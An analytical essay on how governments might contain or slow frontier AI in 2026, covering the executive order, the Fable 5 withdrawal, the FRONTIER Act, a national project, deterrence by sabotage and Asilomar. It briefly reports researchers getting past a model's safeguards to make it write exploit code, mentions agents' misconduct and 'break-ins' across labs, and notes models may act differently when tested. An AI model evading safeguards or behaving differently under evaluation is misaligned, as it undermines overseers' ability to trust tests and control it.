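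A board has the formal power to overrule a chief executive, but it may not be able to do so in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Although the dispute was not about a particular release, a board that tried to withhold a very valuable system would probably face the same pressure.

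### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. In the administration's view, advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new national security concerns, which the government wants to deal with by working with industry, without "overly burdensome regulation".

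Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The period ends when these partners get the model, which is earlier than the public release that people often describe as its end. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had wanted 14.

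Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models.

The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. When the government learned of this, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

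Anthropic then tested how unusual the behaviour was. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days.

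If Anthropic's tests are right, the government withdrew a model over something anyone could do with older models, though Anthropic is an interested party. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It adds that the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the decision was a safety measure or a punishment.

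The episode was also encouraging in one respect, because an outside team found a flaw in the safeguards and the company fixed it in under three weeks. A government with a published threshold could have demanded the same fix without cutting off every user.

### Is it licensing?

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE (2026), the company said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, news came that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, but the White House denied having approved or disapproved anything, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

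Critics on the left and the right call this licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a request is not voluntary when the government has just punished another company. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it objects to a president holding that power alone and in secret. A president could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a competitor of a company his family had invested in. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

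Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a statute authorising it. Export controls let it achieve a similar result under a law written for another purpose.

The critics are mostly right, though the evidence comes from only two companies and OpenAI's wait lasted 12 days. In some ways the companies had less protection than licence applicants, who normally know the standard they must meet and the deadline for a decision, and can appeal.

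### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on 1 August and showed it to a few large companies at the White House three days later. The administration decided not to publish it, so that only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The known details of the framework come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes models with published weights. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limited employee access.

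The limit on employees' use matters most for a contained system. American rules had barely restricted a company's own use of an unreleased model, and this limit could briefly stop a company from using a new model to build the next one. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies were told to submit models as close to launch as possible. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A limit that starts just before launch would not cover most of that use.

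Smaller developers worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Nolan reports that even companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model, or what that would involve. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that were not briefed may stay out because they know too little. The Next Web reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that rules restrain companies only if people outside the companies know them.

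The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them and attackers could learn which abilities the government cannot yet detect. That argument doesn't apply to who is covered, how long a review lasts or how a company can contest the result. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

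### The FRONTIER Act

Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan introduced a bill proposing a civilian alternative on 23 July. Trahan told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bill went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an assessor licensed by that official. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company controls catastrophic risks well enough, including risks from internal use. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of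 Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use:

- **A provisional order** can last up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the government must show adequate evidence.
- **A final order** lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new written finding. The Secretary must publish it, though with redactions, and the company can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

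Congress would get a copy of either order within three days. Violating one could cost $10 million a day, a far more serious threat than the fines in the state laws.

Under this bill, a company could still release a model without permission, and the government would have to justify stopping it. That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it suits a first AGI badly. The main worry about such a system may be that nobody understands it, and it is hard to base a finding of imminent danger on a lack of understanding. To enforce the 1.3-year pause that Bostrom's model often produces, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and four renewals, each with a new finding.

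Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Bostrom's calculation, in which the right date can move by decades depending on whose benefits count. The bill leaves the assessors and the under secretary to decide whose benefits count. The company would also be the assessors' client, although they could lose their licence for lacking independence.

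The Act would be the only lawful way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision is aimed at episodes like the one in June, but it might not prevent them, because the bill sets the same high bar for a catastrophe as California's SB 53. A government that acted over a lesser danger, as the Commerce Department arguably did with Fable 5, could say that the provision did not apply.

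In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte stresses the benefit of one national standard. The drawback is that states could no longer add their own requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports.

### A single national project

Some people would replace the competing companies with one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would end up running such a project whether or not anyone planned it.

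Merging the companies into one project would remove the pressure from domestic rivals that, in the race model, leads teams to cut precautions. The project could then use its whole lead over foreign competitors to study the system, while a private company can use only its lead over the next company. The merged project could also have military-grade security and put the best safety researchers from every company on the same system.

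How much time this gains depends on foreign competitors. Nolan describes new Chinese models as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". If China is only a few months behind, a single project gains a few months at most. It might gain less, because China could respond to the merger by speeding up.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought a single project's effect on racing and security was unclear, but that it would concentrate power much more than several projects would, and they tentatively opposed it. Today a company that abused its system would face competitors with systems nearly as good, and a government that abused its power would need help from companies that might refuse. Under a single project, the same few officials would control both the best system and the state.

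Having a single project would also reduce scrutiny. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and METR was able to compare agents' misconduct across four companies. A single project would have no such comparisons unless it set up independent teams.

A national project might be worth its dangers if courts, legislators and outside scientists could see inside it. In practice, such projects tend to exclude them for the sake of better security.

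### Why a secret project might invite sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that other states would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that the rival would either keep control of the system and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens other states' survival, which gives them a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.

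They also have the means. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, which are large and hard to hide. If every state knows this, none should expect to succeed in a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep this deterrence stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to be reassured.

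The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but this kind requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, based on uncertain intelligence. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, doubted soon after publication that such threats would be stable. The attacker must also know when to act, but there is no agreed test for AGI, and a project that improves its software on existing computers may give few outward signs.

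Sabotage may also do no more than delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Copies of a model's weights are much easier to replace than centrifuges.

Even if deterrence works less well than Hendrycks and colleagues hope, their argument counts against combining containment with secrecy. From outside, a state studying a powerful system in isolation looks just like one preparing to use it. An attack on the computers could also break the isolation. A government that wants time for research therefore has a reason to tell its rivals that the system is contained and let them check.

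### Verifying a slowdown

Many of the people who build these systems want governments to be able to make such checks. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for tools that could slow automated AI research, developed with international coordination. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Dario Amodei was among them. The count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter. He also names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, as signatories.

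The signatories are asking governments to help slow down their own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but fears doing it alone. The signatories therefore want a way to confirm that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

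Inspectors can already count chips and measure a data centre's power use, which would reveal whether a large site is idle. But the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run automated researchers, so knowing that a site is busy reveals little about how it is being used. To check that a company is not using a withheld model to build its successor, somebody has to read the company's records of who used the model and for what. The August framework reportedly requires such logs, but it is voluntary and the review lasts at most 30 days.

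Governments have responded weakly. The White House briefed companies on its framework a week after the letter, but no reported part of the framework provides for a wider slowdown. The FRONTIER Act, introduced five days before the letter, would let officials suspend one developer's work but not control the pace of all developers. The NSA reportedly asked for a pause in code-breaking research, but even after that it insisted that it was not slowing AI.

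An international body could in principle apply one rule to everybody, and it would have no commercial interest in the release. The nearest precedent, international control of nuclear technology, is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans would not give up the bombs first. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has the more modest powers of inspecting what states have declared and reporting violations. States can also withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most of these inspections, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. A similar agency for AI could verify a pause, but the United States and China seem unlikely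 to let one decide when to release their best systems.

### Asilomar

Biologists once lifted containment in stages and argued about it in public. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Paul Berg postponed an experiment of this kind, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to halt the riskiest work.

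About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the halt. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers spoke, and journalists attended on condition that they held their stories until the end. The meeting replaced the halt with rules graded by risk. Experiments that seemed riskier needed stricter laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits.

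The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into rules in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. Researchers then studied whether the feared dangers were real. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain could not easily become one that caused epidemics. NIH scientists working in a maximum-security laboratory put the genes of a mouse virus into the bacteria, and mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and again over the next few years, until most gene-splicing needed only ordinary precautions.

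Scientists contained the organisms while publishing what they learned about them, and an agency that could withhold grants decided when the evidence was good enough to start lifting restrictions. It did not require a complete understanding first. Local people also had a say. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, delayed some of Harvard's work for months until a panel of residents had reviewed it.

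Much of this would not carry over to AI. The NIH had power over academics because they depended on its money, but its rules bound private companies only if they volunteered, and the leading AI developers are private companies with enormous sums at stake. The biologists could also relax because the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared, whereas the incidents of 2026 mostly suggested that the danger from AI was greater than feared. Their bacteria changed little from year to year, so a result from 1977 was still good in 1979, while an AI company may replace its model before anyone has finished testing it. Bacteria also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, which may not be true of an AI model.
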